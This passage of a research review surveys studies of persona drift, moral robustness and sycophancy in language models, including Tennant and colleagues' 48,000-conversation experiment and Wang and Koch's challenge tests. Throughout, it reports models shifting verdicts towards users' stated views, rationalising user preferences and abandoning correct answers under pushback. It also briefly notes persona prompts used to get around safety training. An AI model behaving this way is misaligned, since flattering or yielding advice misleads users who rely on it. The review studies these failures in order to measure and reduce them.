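The default assistant persona, which serves as the baseline, can also drift during a conversation. Lu and colleagues tested three models without a system prompt, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each of four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. They then measured where the replies fell on the Assistant Axis. The models stayed close to the default in coding and writing but moved well away from it in therapy-like talk and philosophy. This pattern was the same for all three tested models and all three simulated users.

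A reply's position on the axis depended strongly on what the user had just written. A statistical model based only on the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far a reply had moved from the one before. Replies to emotional disclosures and to demands that the language model describe its inner experience tended to be far from the default, while replies to technical questions and limited tasks stayed close to it. Users respond to what came before, so the latest message isn't fully independent of the earlier conversation, but the pattern looks more like a response to the current topic than a steady fading.

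The questions in a test of moral persistence could move a model away from its default or back toward it. A dilemma from a distressed user might move the baseline away from the default. A request to "rate this from 1 to 7" resembles the limited tasks that keep a model near its default, so it could bring the default back just as the tester tries to measure the persona. Lu and colleagues didn't measure moral verdicts, and a position on the axis wouldn't determine them, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default but the demon produced more harmful answers.

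In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested drift in long programming sessions, where one might expect little of it. They paused real sessions between people and coding assistants at different points and asked an unrelated question on a side branch, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?". A judge scored how closely each answer fitted the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. The same model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length, so the difference in scores measures the effect of the session's content separately from its length.

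In one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real history than after the filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83, GPT-5 by 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.1 not at all. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20, GPT-6 hardly changed and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between, so newer models aren't always more stable. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first test point and shrank slightly after that.

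The size of these drops is uncertain because the average over the 57 sessions varied with the judge model, from below zero to above it. In the comparison of 23 models, the conversation history also came from a Claude model, so the others may partly have been imitating Claude's voice. The models mainly changed in how readily they expressed preferences and feelings, and they still answered correctly when asked who they were. A model that states preferences more freely might also give firmer moral verdicts, but Ding and colleagues didn't test that.

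When two models talk to each other, their default behavior can drift towards an endpoint typical of the model. Ko and Geiping describe an earlier Anthropic finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with almost no words. In Ko and Geiping's own debates, copies of the same model began with replies much like those of other models but ended with replies characteristic of their own model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

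Pairing different models brought their final replies closer together, by 23.6% on average, but one partner often moved much more than the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Many studies of long conversations use a language model to simulate the user, and that simulated user could be pulling the tested model towards its own habits. Fixed user messages, like those in *Persistent Personas?*, avoid this.

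Drift in the default's answers changes the persona effect E(t), even when the persona's answers stay the same. Researchers therefore have to test the default again at turn 30, after a conversation on the same topic, rather than reuse its answers from turn 1.

### What brings a persona or the default back

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of its persona. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four judge models rated 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54.

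Some conversations included a reminder after messages 8, 16 and 24. Others included one only when the score had moved more than about four points from its value after the first four messages. The reminder was either the full persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In another condition, a separate model compared the current symptoms with the early ones and wrote a specific correction.

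| Reminder | Average score at first check | Average score at last check | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

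Without a reminder, the score fell by almost three quarters. Every kind of reminder slowed the decline after the second check, but none stopped it. Giving reminders only after drift appeared had no reliable overall advantage over a fixed schedule, and it usually led to more reminders. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder.

The specific corrections had by far the largest effect, but the model that wrote them had the list of symptoms the judges used for scoring, so it could instruct the student to show exactly the behaviour that would raise the score. A comparable correction in a moral test would come close to telling the model which verdict to give.

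The reminders also wore off quickly. In a follow-up analysis, the score changed by less than one point on average when a reminder came between two checks, but fell by about five points when none did. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the intervals without a reminder include the early decline before any reminder was given. The software removed each reminder after a single reply, so reminders that stay in the conversation history might work for longer.

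Restoring a missing system prompt had a more complete effect. When Fraile Navarro put Paul's persona back, the model answered as Paul again in all ten sessions. A user's objection that he was plainly talking to Paul restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 sessions, and even then the recovery could be superficial. In a later repetition, when asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the instruction. These counts use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro developed after the original categories proved ambiguous, but the original scoring showed a similar difference.

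Ding and colleagues inserted an "anchor" exchange of about 78 tokens to restore the default assistant. It contained a reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and an example of a properly formatted answer. Scores rose almost to the maximum on nearly all models. This is limited evidence that the anchor restored the assistant, because many of the test questions were about preferences, and the anchor included the statement that the model had none. On new formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no mention of the assistant's character worked just as well. The anchor may therefore work partly by interrupting the conversation, regardless of what it says about the persona.

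Compaction, in which a coding tool replaces older parts of a long session with a summary, had almost no effect on drift. Across 169 compactions, average drift changed by −0.03 points, within the ±0.08 that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as no meaningful change. This result is for the default assistant, and a summary might affect an assigned persona more, for example if it left out the replies that showed the persona most clearly.

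Lu and colleagues intervened inside the model instead, with a method they call activation capping. At several layers of the network, they replace the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards the default assistant, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose τ is 3 and v has length 1. If the model is at 5, nothing changes, and if it has drifted to 2, the formula moves it back to 3. On prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, this method cut harmful answers from Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by nearly 60%, without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability. It requires access to the model's internal computations, which companies don't usually give to outside users. Because the method holds a model near its default, it would probably weaken an assigned persona such as the hospital administrator.

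## Which changes of moral position are justified

A model's verdict at turn 30 may differ from its first because the persona has faded, or because the user has given it a good reason to change. Suppose the user adds that the neighbour in the nurse's case is allergic to the antibiotic. That danger is a strong reason to report the colleague, so the model's rating should no longer be 4. If the user adds only that it is raining, the rating should stay the same. A test that counted every change as a failure would give its best score to a model that ignored all new information.

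In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) call a model morally robust if its verdicts respond to relevant new considerations but stay the same when the user makes an irrelevant remark, states a preferred answer, reorders the arguments or spreads them over more turns. A model can therefore fail by changing its verdicts too much or too little. Costa, Alves and Vicente used "moral robustness" much more narrowly, to mean agreement between repeated runs.

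The standard builds on earlier work about moral competence, including *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026) by Julia Haas and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the new study. Tennant and colleagues consider a model competent only if it reaches acceptable verdicts for appropriate moral reasons, which excludes a model that recommends the right action only because the user hinted at it.

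### Conclusions that a new fact can overturn

In deductive logic, a new premise never removes a conclusion. If Γ is a set of premises, φ is a conclusion that follows from them and ψ is any further premise, then

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ

Moral reasoning is what philosophers call defeasible and logicians call non-monotonic, which means that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before. In Tennant and colleagues' example, you have promised to meet a friend for coffee, so you ought to go. On the way, you learn that your child has had a medical emergency, and now it would be wrong to keep the promise. Both conclusions were reasonable given what you knew at the time. A change in a model's verdict is therefore not evidence of bad reasoning until we know what information the model received between the two verdicts.

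*ClarifyDelphi* (2022) turned this idea into a training method. It used Delphi, a model that judges short descriptions of actions. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is nice by default, and learning that the person is a colleague strengthens that judgment. The method trained a second model to ask questions about such situations, rewarding questions whose possible answers would lead Delphi to the most different judgments.

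This suggests defining a fact as relevant if learning it could change the verdict. But that definition depends on who gives the verdict. If the colour of the cup wrongly changed Delphi's verdict, the colour would count as relevant. Someone still has to decide, on moral grounds, which changes should matter, and Tennant and colleagues do so before they test any model.

### The argument for invariance

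Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A competent moral reasoner reaches acceptable verdicts for appropriate reasons.
2. Irrelevant remarks, the user's preferred view, the order of the arguments and the number of turns aren't reasons for or against an action.
3. If a model gives conflicting verdicts on the same dilemma when only one of these features changes, something other than a reason has changed its verdict.
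4. The model's reasoning is therefore flawed, whichever verdict is better.

Tennant and colleagues compare this to arithmetic. If a model answers that 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5, it has made a mistake, and researchers can tell without reading its working. Checking for similar inconsistencies would let them test moral reasoning without agreeing on the correct verdicts or grading long justifications.

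Stable verdicts don't show that a model reasons well, although unstable ones may reveal a flaw. A model that recommended every action anyone proposed would pass every test of invariance. The standard therefore also requires the model to respond to relevant considerations. Even a model that meets both requirements could be consistently wrong about what matters.

The comparison with arithmetic is also weaker for evenly balanced dilemmas. A sum has only one correct answer, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. When both options in a dilemma are defensible, a person could choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without making a mistake. On Tennant and colleagues' scale, which runs from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it), a move from 0.25 to −0.25 counts as a flip, although both answers express only a weak preference. A move from 1 to 0.25 is larger but doesn't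 count as a flip.

If a model were only breaking ties, it should favour the first argument about as often as the last. Consistently favouring the last argument is harder to defend, because the model's advice to the user then depends on the order of the arguments.

Even the order in which a user presents considerations may carry some information. "It's cheap, but it comes from a sweatshop" suggests a different leaning from "It comes from a sweatshop, but it's cheap." Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a user may raise a consideration late in order to persuade the model. In that case, an order effect could partly be a response to the user's apparent opinion, and whether it is a fault depends on how much that opinion should count.

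### How much a user's opinion should count

A user often knows more about a case than they have written down. The person who describes the nurse's colleague may know that he has taken medicine before, or that the hospital throws away leftover antibiotics every evening. Their opinion can therefore be evidence about facts the model can't see. If one treats the question as having a right answer, Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

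odds after the opinion = odds before × P(opinion | reporting is right) / P(opinion | reporting is wrong)

Suppose this user would favour reporting in 80% of cases where reporting is right and in 40% of cases where it is wrong. The ratio is 2, so even odds (50%) become two to one (67%). If the colleague is the user's close friend and the user would oppose reporting in either case, the ratio is 1 and the opinion should have no effect. Repeating an opinion should have no further effect unless the user adds a reason.

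Some decisions also depend on what the user wants. One of Tennant and colleagues' dilemmas is about a couple who are considering a surrogate mother after several years of trying to conceive, but worry about exploiting another woman's body. Their wish for a child is relevant to whether they should pursue surrogacy, and a model that ignored it would give poor advice, even though the wish can't settle whether surrogacy is exploitative.

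Philosophers have a separate debate about what to do when someone simply disagrees. Frances and Matheson (2018), in *Disagreement*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe four views of disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well placed to judge a question:

- On the Equal Weight View, a peer's opinion counts as much as one's own. If one person is 80% confident that the nurse should report and the other is 20% confident, both should end up near 50%.
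- On the Steadfast View, one may sometimes keep one's original confidence.
- On the Justificationist View, the right response depends on how well justified one's confidence was to begin with.
- On the Total Evidence View, one has to weigh the disagreement together with the original evidence, so a person who assessed that evidence correctly may move less.

The case for steadfastness, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* presents it, is that it lets people trust their own judgment and prevents others from vetoing it. But steadfastness can turn into dogmatism. Giving way to peers avoids this, but it means losing confidence in beliefs that may have been well founded.

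None of the four views justifies a model in adopting the user's answer just because the user stated it. Even under the Equal Weight View, the model should move only halfway, and the user should move halfway too. That view also assumes that the two are peers. Frances and Matheson treat disagreement with people whose reliability is unknown as a separate case, and a model does not know how reliable most chatbot users are.

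When researchers choose a dilemma because reasonable people disagree about it, many users are likely to take each side, so one user's opinion adds little evidence about which side is right. That opinion could justify a small shift in the model's position, especially if the user knows the people involved, but a large shift would need a reason or a fact.

So the second premise is too strong. A better version would be that a user's preference should change the verdict only to the extent that it reveals something about the facts or the user's legitimate interests. This version is harder to test, because nobody knows how large the justified change is in each case.

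### 48,000 short conversations

To test the standard, Tennant and colleagues took 200 dilemmas from MoReBench, an existing collection. Half were about everyday life and half about riskier situations an AI agent might face. Each came with one reason for a proposed action and one against it. In one everyday case, the user has a small budget for a charity event and is in a dollar store where the goods come from sweatshops.

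A script supplied the user's messages. The user described the case, gave both reasons and finally asked, "So what do I do?" The tested models were Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They answered freely at every turn, with reasoning on, a temperature of 0 and no persona. Tennant and colleagues varied four things:

- the order of the two reasons
- whether the user gave both reasons in the first message or one in each of the first two
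- whether the user expressed no view, favoured the action or opposed it
- whether the user later added nothing, a relevant consideration or an irrelevant remark, with a version in capital letters for each of the last two

That gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 versions of each dilemma. With 200 dilemmas and four models, the total is 48,000 conversations, none longer than five turns.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then placed each reply on the scale from −1 to 1, which had nine labelled points. On a sample of 50 questions per model, its labels exactly matched human raters' labels 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time. Two of the tested models belong to the same family as the judge, and Tennant and colleagues recommend repeating the work with a judge from another company.

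### Relevant considerations and the weather

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the relevant considerations. It was given each conversation and added a time limit or a physical obstacle that counted against the tested model's latest recommendation. In the everyday dilemmas, these considerations moved the final verdicts by up to 0.66 points in the expected direction, roughly the distance from "it depends" to "do most of it". Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts moved the least, by up to 0.4 points. In the AI-agent dilemmas, its verdicts moved by only 0.15 points on average when the new consideration favoured the action, though they still shifted in response to considerations against it. Claude's results followed the same pattern in a follow-up that introduced a new affected person instead of a new obstacle.

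It is hard to say whether Claude was too rigid, because the standard specifies the direction of a justified change but not its size. In one conversation, a user on holiday discovers that a resort exploits local people and asks whether to expose the management. Claude recommends doing so. The user then reports that armed guards search every departing guest's devices, and asks whether to delete everything and drop the idea. Claude advises against taking any risk on the island and suggests memorising the details and contacting journalists from home. Claude takes the new danger seriously, but its position on the scale would probably change little because it still recommends exposing the resort.

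Claude also remarked that each round had "escalated constraints to justify inaction". Tennant and colleagues consider the possibility that Claude recognised it was being tested. Some suspicion was reasonable, since Gemini's instructions were to make the tested model change its mind or become "wishy-washy".

Each consideration was written for only one version of a dilemma and reused in the others. Where the tested model already leaned the other way, a consideration meant as an objection may have supported its view. The considerations also tend to mix facts with moral reasons. For example, a guard who searches luggage makes exposure more dangerous but also partly impossible, and a model could respond to the second point without any moral reasoning.

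The irrelevant remarks, about pleasant things such as the weather, changed the average verdict by at most 0.027 points, well within the ±0.20 that Tennant and colleagues had set in advance as negligible. Capital letters had no effect either. This test is fairly easy to pass. A detail that resembles a moral reason, such as the colleague's good reputation in an unrelated job, would be harder to ignore than the weather.

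### The user's preferred answer

In the conversations with a user view, a prewritten first reply from the model asked what the user thought, and the user answered "I think I should" or "I think I should not", followed by the action. The Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro then moved towards the user by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale's two-point length. All three models' shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Claude Opus 4.6 didn't move significantly in either direction.

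These averages all fall within the ±0.20-point range that counted as negligible for remarks about the weather, so by that criterion the user's view made no practical difference on average. But the largest average shift, in Gemini 3.1 Pro, was nearly five times as large as that model's response to irrelevant remarks, and some individual verdicts moved by as much as 1.5 points. With only one run per conversation, it isn't clear how many of those large shifts were due to the user's view and how many were random.

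To compare the models, Tennant and colleagues fitted a regression for ordered ratings:

log [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θ_k − η

Here Y is the final verdict, θ_k is a threshold for each point k on the scale, and η is the sum of the effects of the conditions and the particular dilemma. A condition that raises η by b multiplies the odds of a verdict above any given point by e^b. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, η was 0.62 higher when the user favoured the action than when the user opposed it, which multiplies the odds by about 1.85. A verdict that would otherwise be above a given point half the time would then be above it 65% of the time.

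The table gives this multiplier for each model, calculated from the regression results. A value of 1 means no effect, and higher values mean verdicts were more favourable to the action.

| Model | User favours the action instead of opposing it | Favourable reason comes last, in separate turns | Favourable reason comes last, in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.85 | 1.66 | 1.02 |
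| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.77 | 1.55 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.04 |

The prewritten question to the user appeared only in conversations where the user expressed a view, so it could have influenced the comparison with conversations where the user didn't. The question can't explain the whole result, because users who favoured the action moved the three models in the opposite direction from users who opposed it.

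### Moral deliberative sycophancy

A model could also keep its verdict but adapt its reasons to please the user, or construct a convincing case for whatever the user prefers. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, as distinct from moral verdict sycophancy, in which the final answer changes. Plausible reasons in a single conversation can't rule out deliberative sycophancy, because the same model might have defended the opposite conclusion just as fluently to a different user.

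In the charity case, a user told Gemini 3.1 Pro that they were inclined to buy the cheap goods. Gemini explained why the choice made sense, presented the opposing view and suggested compromises. After a short exchange about the weather, it recommended buying the goods, partly because the user already felt this was "the most practical choice". Using the user's preference as a reason looks sycophantic. The recommendation itself isn't suspicious, because GPT-5.4 Pro gave a similar one to a user who had expressed no view.

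A judge model searched for such cases systematically by flagging language that seemed to rationalise the user's view. It flagged more of it when the user had stated a view, especially in the next reply, and more in the models whose verdicts moved furthest towards the user's.

The rationalising language is weaker evidence than the shifts in verdicts. The judge saw the proposed action and the model's reply, but its instructions didn't specify which side the user had taken. It also flagged rationalising language when the user had taken no side. Tennant and colleagues suggest that future work match the content of the rationalisation to the user's view. Their experiment shows a small effect of the user's preference on verdicts in three models, and gives some indication that the models' reasons change with that preference.

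A model's statements about changing its mind can also be misleading. Another judge looked for phrases such as "this changes everything". These phrases were most common after relevant new considerations, but they also appeared when the user had only spread the original reasons over two messages. In the everyday dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro used them much more than the other models, but it didn't change its verdicts more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

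### Order and number of turns

Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped 13 to 22% of final verdicts, depending on the model. Giving them in separate messages instead of one flipped 10 to 24%.

All four models showed a recency effect when the reasons came in separate turns (p < 0.001), and none showed a significant effect of order when both came in one message. Claude Opus 4.6 is an interesting case, because the user's stated preference hardly affected it but the order of the reasons did. A model that resists one irrelevant influence may still give way to another. (Tennant and colleagues use the word "priming" for flips towards the first reason, which psychologists would usually call a primacy effect.)

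Some changes of position during these conversations are justified. Suppose the reason for an action is worth +0.5 points and the reason against it is worth −0.5. A model given the favourable reason first should start at +0.5 and fall to 0 after the second reason. With the order reversed, it should rise from −0.5 to 0. Both orders should end at 0 because the model then has the same information. A model with a recency effect overshoots 0, toward the reason it was given last.

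One possible explanation is that a reason in a separate message looks like an objection to the model's first recommendation, so the model concedes too much. Tennant and colleagues mention another, that models of this type may track changing situations poorly. Separate turns lowered verdicts in all four models when the reason against came last, but raised them significantly only in Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro when the favourable reason came last.

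The flip rates include an unknown amount of noise. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation once, with one random seed per model, because more runs would have cost too much. They note that the companies' systems can give different answers even at a temperature of 0, but they don't report or correct for how often identical conversations led to different verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests of other models, repetition alone changed between 3.9 and 13.4% of verdicts, so noise could account for a substantial part of the 10 to 24% flip rates. Noise can't easily explain the recency effect, because random changes wouldn't favour the last reason in all four models.

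If the last message before the final question contains an argument against reporting the nurse's colleague, the rating may fall even though the persona is as strong as before. Any study that measures a persona after a long conversation therefore has to give the default assistant the same arguments in the same order, or the recency effect could be mistaken for a fading persona.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

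Two of the companies whose models Tennant and colleagues tested have published standards for disagreement. One is Anthropic, whose main document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), describes the character and behaviour it wants from Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment and nuance in real decisions, including under "moral uncertainty and disagreement", and to meet high standards of honesty.

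*Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026), a collection of research notes, quotes two more specific principles from Anthropic. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and deliberately vague answers meant to placate people are a form of "epistemic cowardice". A model that retreated from 0.75 on Tennant and colleagues' scale to "it depends" because the user was annoyed would violate the second principle, even though it never took the user's side.

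Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company used an automatic classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, maintained its positions when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The quoted description doesn't distinguish challenges that give Claude a good reason to change its position from those that don't, so the classifier might count some justified revisions as sycophantic.

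OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company still wants its models to approach questions objectively. Users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what the person seems to want to hear.

The Model Spec allows a user's priorities to affect advice. In one example, the model helps someone compare job offers and takes into account that they earlier mentioned wanting predictable hours. It has to make this assumption visible so that the user can correct it. This is close to the revised second premise. A user's interests, but not their hope for a certain answer, can be a reason in a decision about their own life.

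*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage that distinguishes a verdict from a decision. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to help them reflect. But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have already made. A model could therefore explain to the nurse why it still thinks she should report, and also help her think through the decision to keep quiet.

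The same commentary criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them a poor guide to difficult cases. The passages quoted here from the two companies' principles don't specify how far a model should move when a thoughtful user disagrees and offers no new facts. Both sets of principles also describe intended behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised document.

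Under OpenAI's rule, a developer who assigns the hospital administrator persona has explicitly asked for a perspective, so the persona's effect on the first verdict is legitimate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues built similar variation into their training data. They paired each of 156 dilemmas with five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and care ethics, to produce 780 prompts. The facts of each dilemma stay the same across its five prompts while the principle changes, and different principles can justify different verdicts.

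Learning about the allergic neighbour should still move the administrator's rating towards reporting, though perhaps by less than it moves the default assistant's, because the administrator's rating was already 6. If the user only repeats that loyalty matters more, the administrator has no new reason to change its rating. A drop to 4 would then mean the model had failed to keep the assigned perspective, even though the default assistant would have answered 4.

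## What makes a model keep or give up a challenged position

A user who tells a model it is wrong, without saying why, gives it little reason to change its verdict. Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested how often models change it anyway. They showed 13 models pictures of people's behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was morally wrong. They then sent each picture again with the model's own answer and a message disputing it.

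For this test, the model must give its first verdict without the user's opinion in the conversation, so that it has a position to reverse. If the user's opinion comes first and the model agrees, it may be giving way, or it may have reached the same view by itself.

On 1,264 real-world images, GPT-4o flipped 2.5% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.6%, but InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, flipped 65.6%. On 600 synthetic images, they flipped 8.7%, 6.2% and 60.8%, respectively.

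Some of these flips have little to do with agreeing with the user. After the objection, Qwen2-VL-2B called all 600 synthetic images morally wrong, including the 27% it had already called wrong, where the user was now defending the behaviour. Its flip rate of 73% is therefore the share of images it had first found acceptable. GPT-4o's low flip rate understates how often it gave up its position. On the real-world images, the share of cases where it gave no clear verdict rose from 22% to 45% after the objection, and Rabby and colleagues don't count a change from a clear verdict to an unclear one as a flip.

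The test also never has the user ask for a second look without disagreeing. Some flips could therefore come from repeating the question or from changing the format, since only the second answer included a justification. Random variation is unlikely to explain the largest flip rates. In one variant, Rabby and colleagues deleted the conversation after the objection and had InternVL3.5-38B judge five slightly different versions of each image from scratch. The majority verdict differed from the model's first verdict for only 7.0% of the real-world images. Tone also matters, since with a merely suggestive follow-up on 130 images, three of four models never flipped, and the fourth, Qwen2-VL-7B, flipped 1.5% of its verdicts instead of 23.1%.

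*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) includes a neutral condition, but its questions are factual. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and then had a chance to change its answer. When it received advice, it was shown the answer of a fictitious second model and how accurate that model supposedly was. Gemma never changed its answer when it could see that answer and received no advice. When the advice opposed its answer, it changed 39.2% of the time.

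Because the adviser's accuracy is stated, we can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much Gemma's confidence should change. If Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the right amount, while supporting advice changed it by about the right amount.

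Models also abandon correct answers when nobody expresses disagreement. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) waited until a model had answered a multiple-choice question correctly, then presented an argument for a wrong option as reasoning that "supports another choice". GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% of its correct answers, Qwen3.5-35B 17.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Ten-sentence arguments were hardly more effective on average than single-sentence ones.

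### How far away the challenger's position is

Wang and Koch challenged models on 78 open moral dilemmas, varying three features of the challenge that aren't themselves reasons: its distance from the model's own position, its supposed source, and the number of opponents. They tested Qwen-2.5 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, along with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen-3.7-Max, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. None of the models had a persona. For each dilemma, they compared the model's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 7 before and after the challenge.

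In one dilemma, a hospital has to choose between a young adult and a middle-aged parent of three. Suppose the model's most probable rating is 5, a slight preference for the parent. In the first study, Wang and Koch sent the dilemma again with the line "Your previous answer was: 5" and a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for another position. If the argument supports a strong preference for the young adult, which is a 1, the distance is

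d = |1 − 5| = 4

All of this came in a single request, so the model received a report of its earlier answer rather than a real earlier turn.

The table shows how many percentage points of probability the argued position gained when it was opposed to the model's own.

| Model | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
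| Qwen-2.5 7B | 20 | 26 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 17 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 47 | 34 | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newer models readily accepted nearby positions but rarely adopted one more than four points away. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, and its largest gain, 16 points, came at a distance of 4.

Wang and Koch estimated the limit by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The estimated breakpoint was 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 4.4) and 4.5 for GPT-5.4 (3.2 to 4.9). They conclude that newer models accept a wider range of views than older ones and resist more sharply beyond it. The evidence for the wider range is thin, because the interval for GPT-4o's breakpoint of 3.6 overlaps with both of these, and the data don't clearly identify a breakpoint for GPT-5.4-mini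 or Qwen-3.7-Max. Much of the decline also happens before the breakpoint, between distances of 2 and 4.

A model can reject a distant position and still move toward it. When the argued position was four points from Claude Sonnet 4.5's original rating, the probability of the original rating fell by about 35 percentage points, but the probability of the argued position barely rose, because the model moved only part of the way. Its average rating covered 46% of the gap when the argued position was at most two points away, and 12% when it was at least four points away. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 47% and 13%. At these rates, an argument for a position two points away moves GPT-5.4's average rating by about 0.9 points, and an argument for one five points away still moves it by about 0.65.

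To check whether distant arguments were simply worse, Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how persuasive and clear the arguments were. Adjusting for those ratings changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19%. A harder problem is that near and far arguments partly concern different dilemmas. GPT-5.4's first answer was at one end of the scale in 63% of cases, which left only 13 opposing arguments at a distance of 2, compared with 62 at a distance of 3. The main regression adjusts for how extreme the first answer was, but 13 cases is a small sample.

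Wang and Koch also suggest that the distance effect is specific to moral judgment, because it mostly disappeared when they asked about facts. But they tested only 17 factual questions on four models, and one model, GPT-5.4-mini, still showed a significant distance effect. They kept only questions that all four models already answered correctly with a probability of at least 0.7, so an argument was less likely to change the answers. The scale also means something different for facts, because a 4 can be a compromise between two defensible options, but between a true and a false answer it indicates only uncertainty. A fairer comparison would use factual questions that are as difficult for the models as the dilemmas.

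### Whose answer it is supposed to be

The second study presented the model with a dilemma and a position it hadn't preferred. One version attributed the position to the model itself, with a line such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3", when its real answer had been 5. Other versions attributed the position to the user or another AI assistant, or told the model to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully. Wang and Koch counted a model as committed if the suggested position became more probable than the model's original answer.

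| Model | "Your previous answer" | User's answer | Another AI's answer | Instruction to consider it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 44% | 17% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 11% | 8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 13% | 14% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% |

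No model adopted the answer attributed to the user more often than the answer attributed to itself. This fits Tennant and colleagues' finding that models shifted only slightly, on average, towards a user's stated view. It suggests that the tendency to stay consistent with an apparent past answer can be stronger than the tendency to please the user.

A smaller test on 20 dilemmas and four models varied the wording of the line. In the pooled results, the word "your" had a significant effect and "Note that" did not. GPT-4o committed in 81% of trials with the full line, but only 24% with "your" alone and 13% with "Note that" alone.

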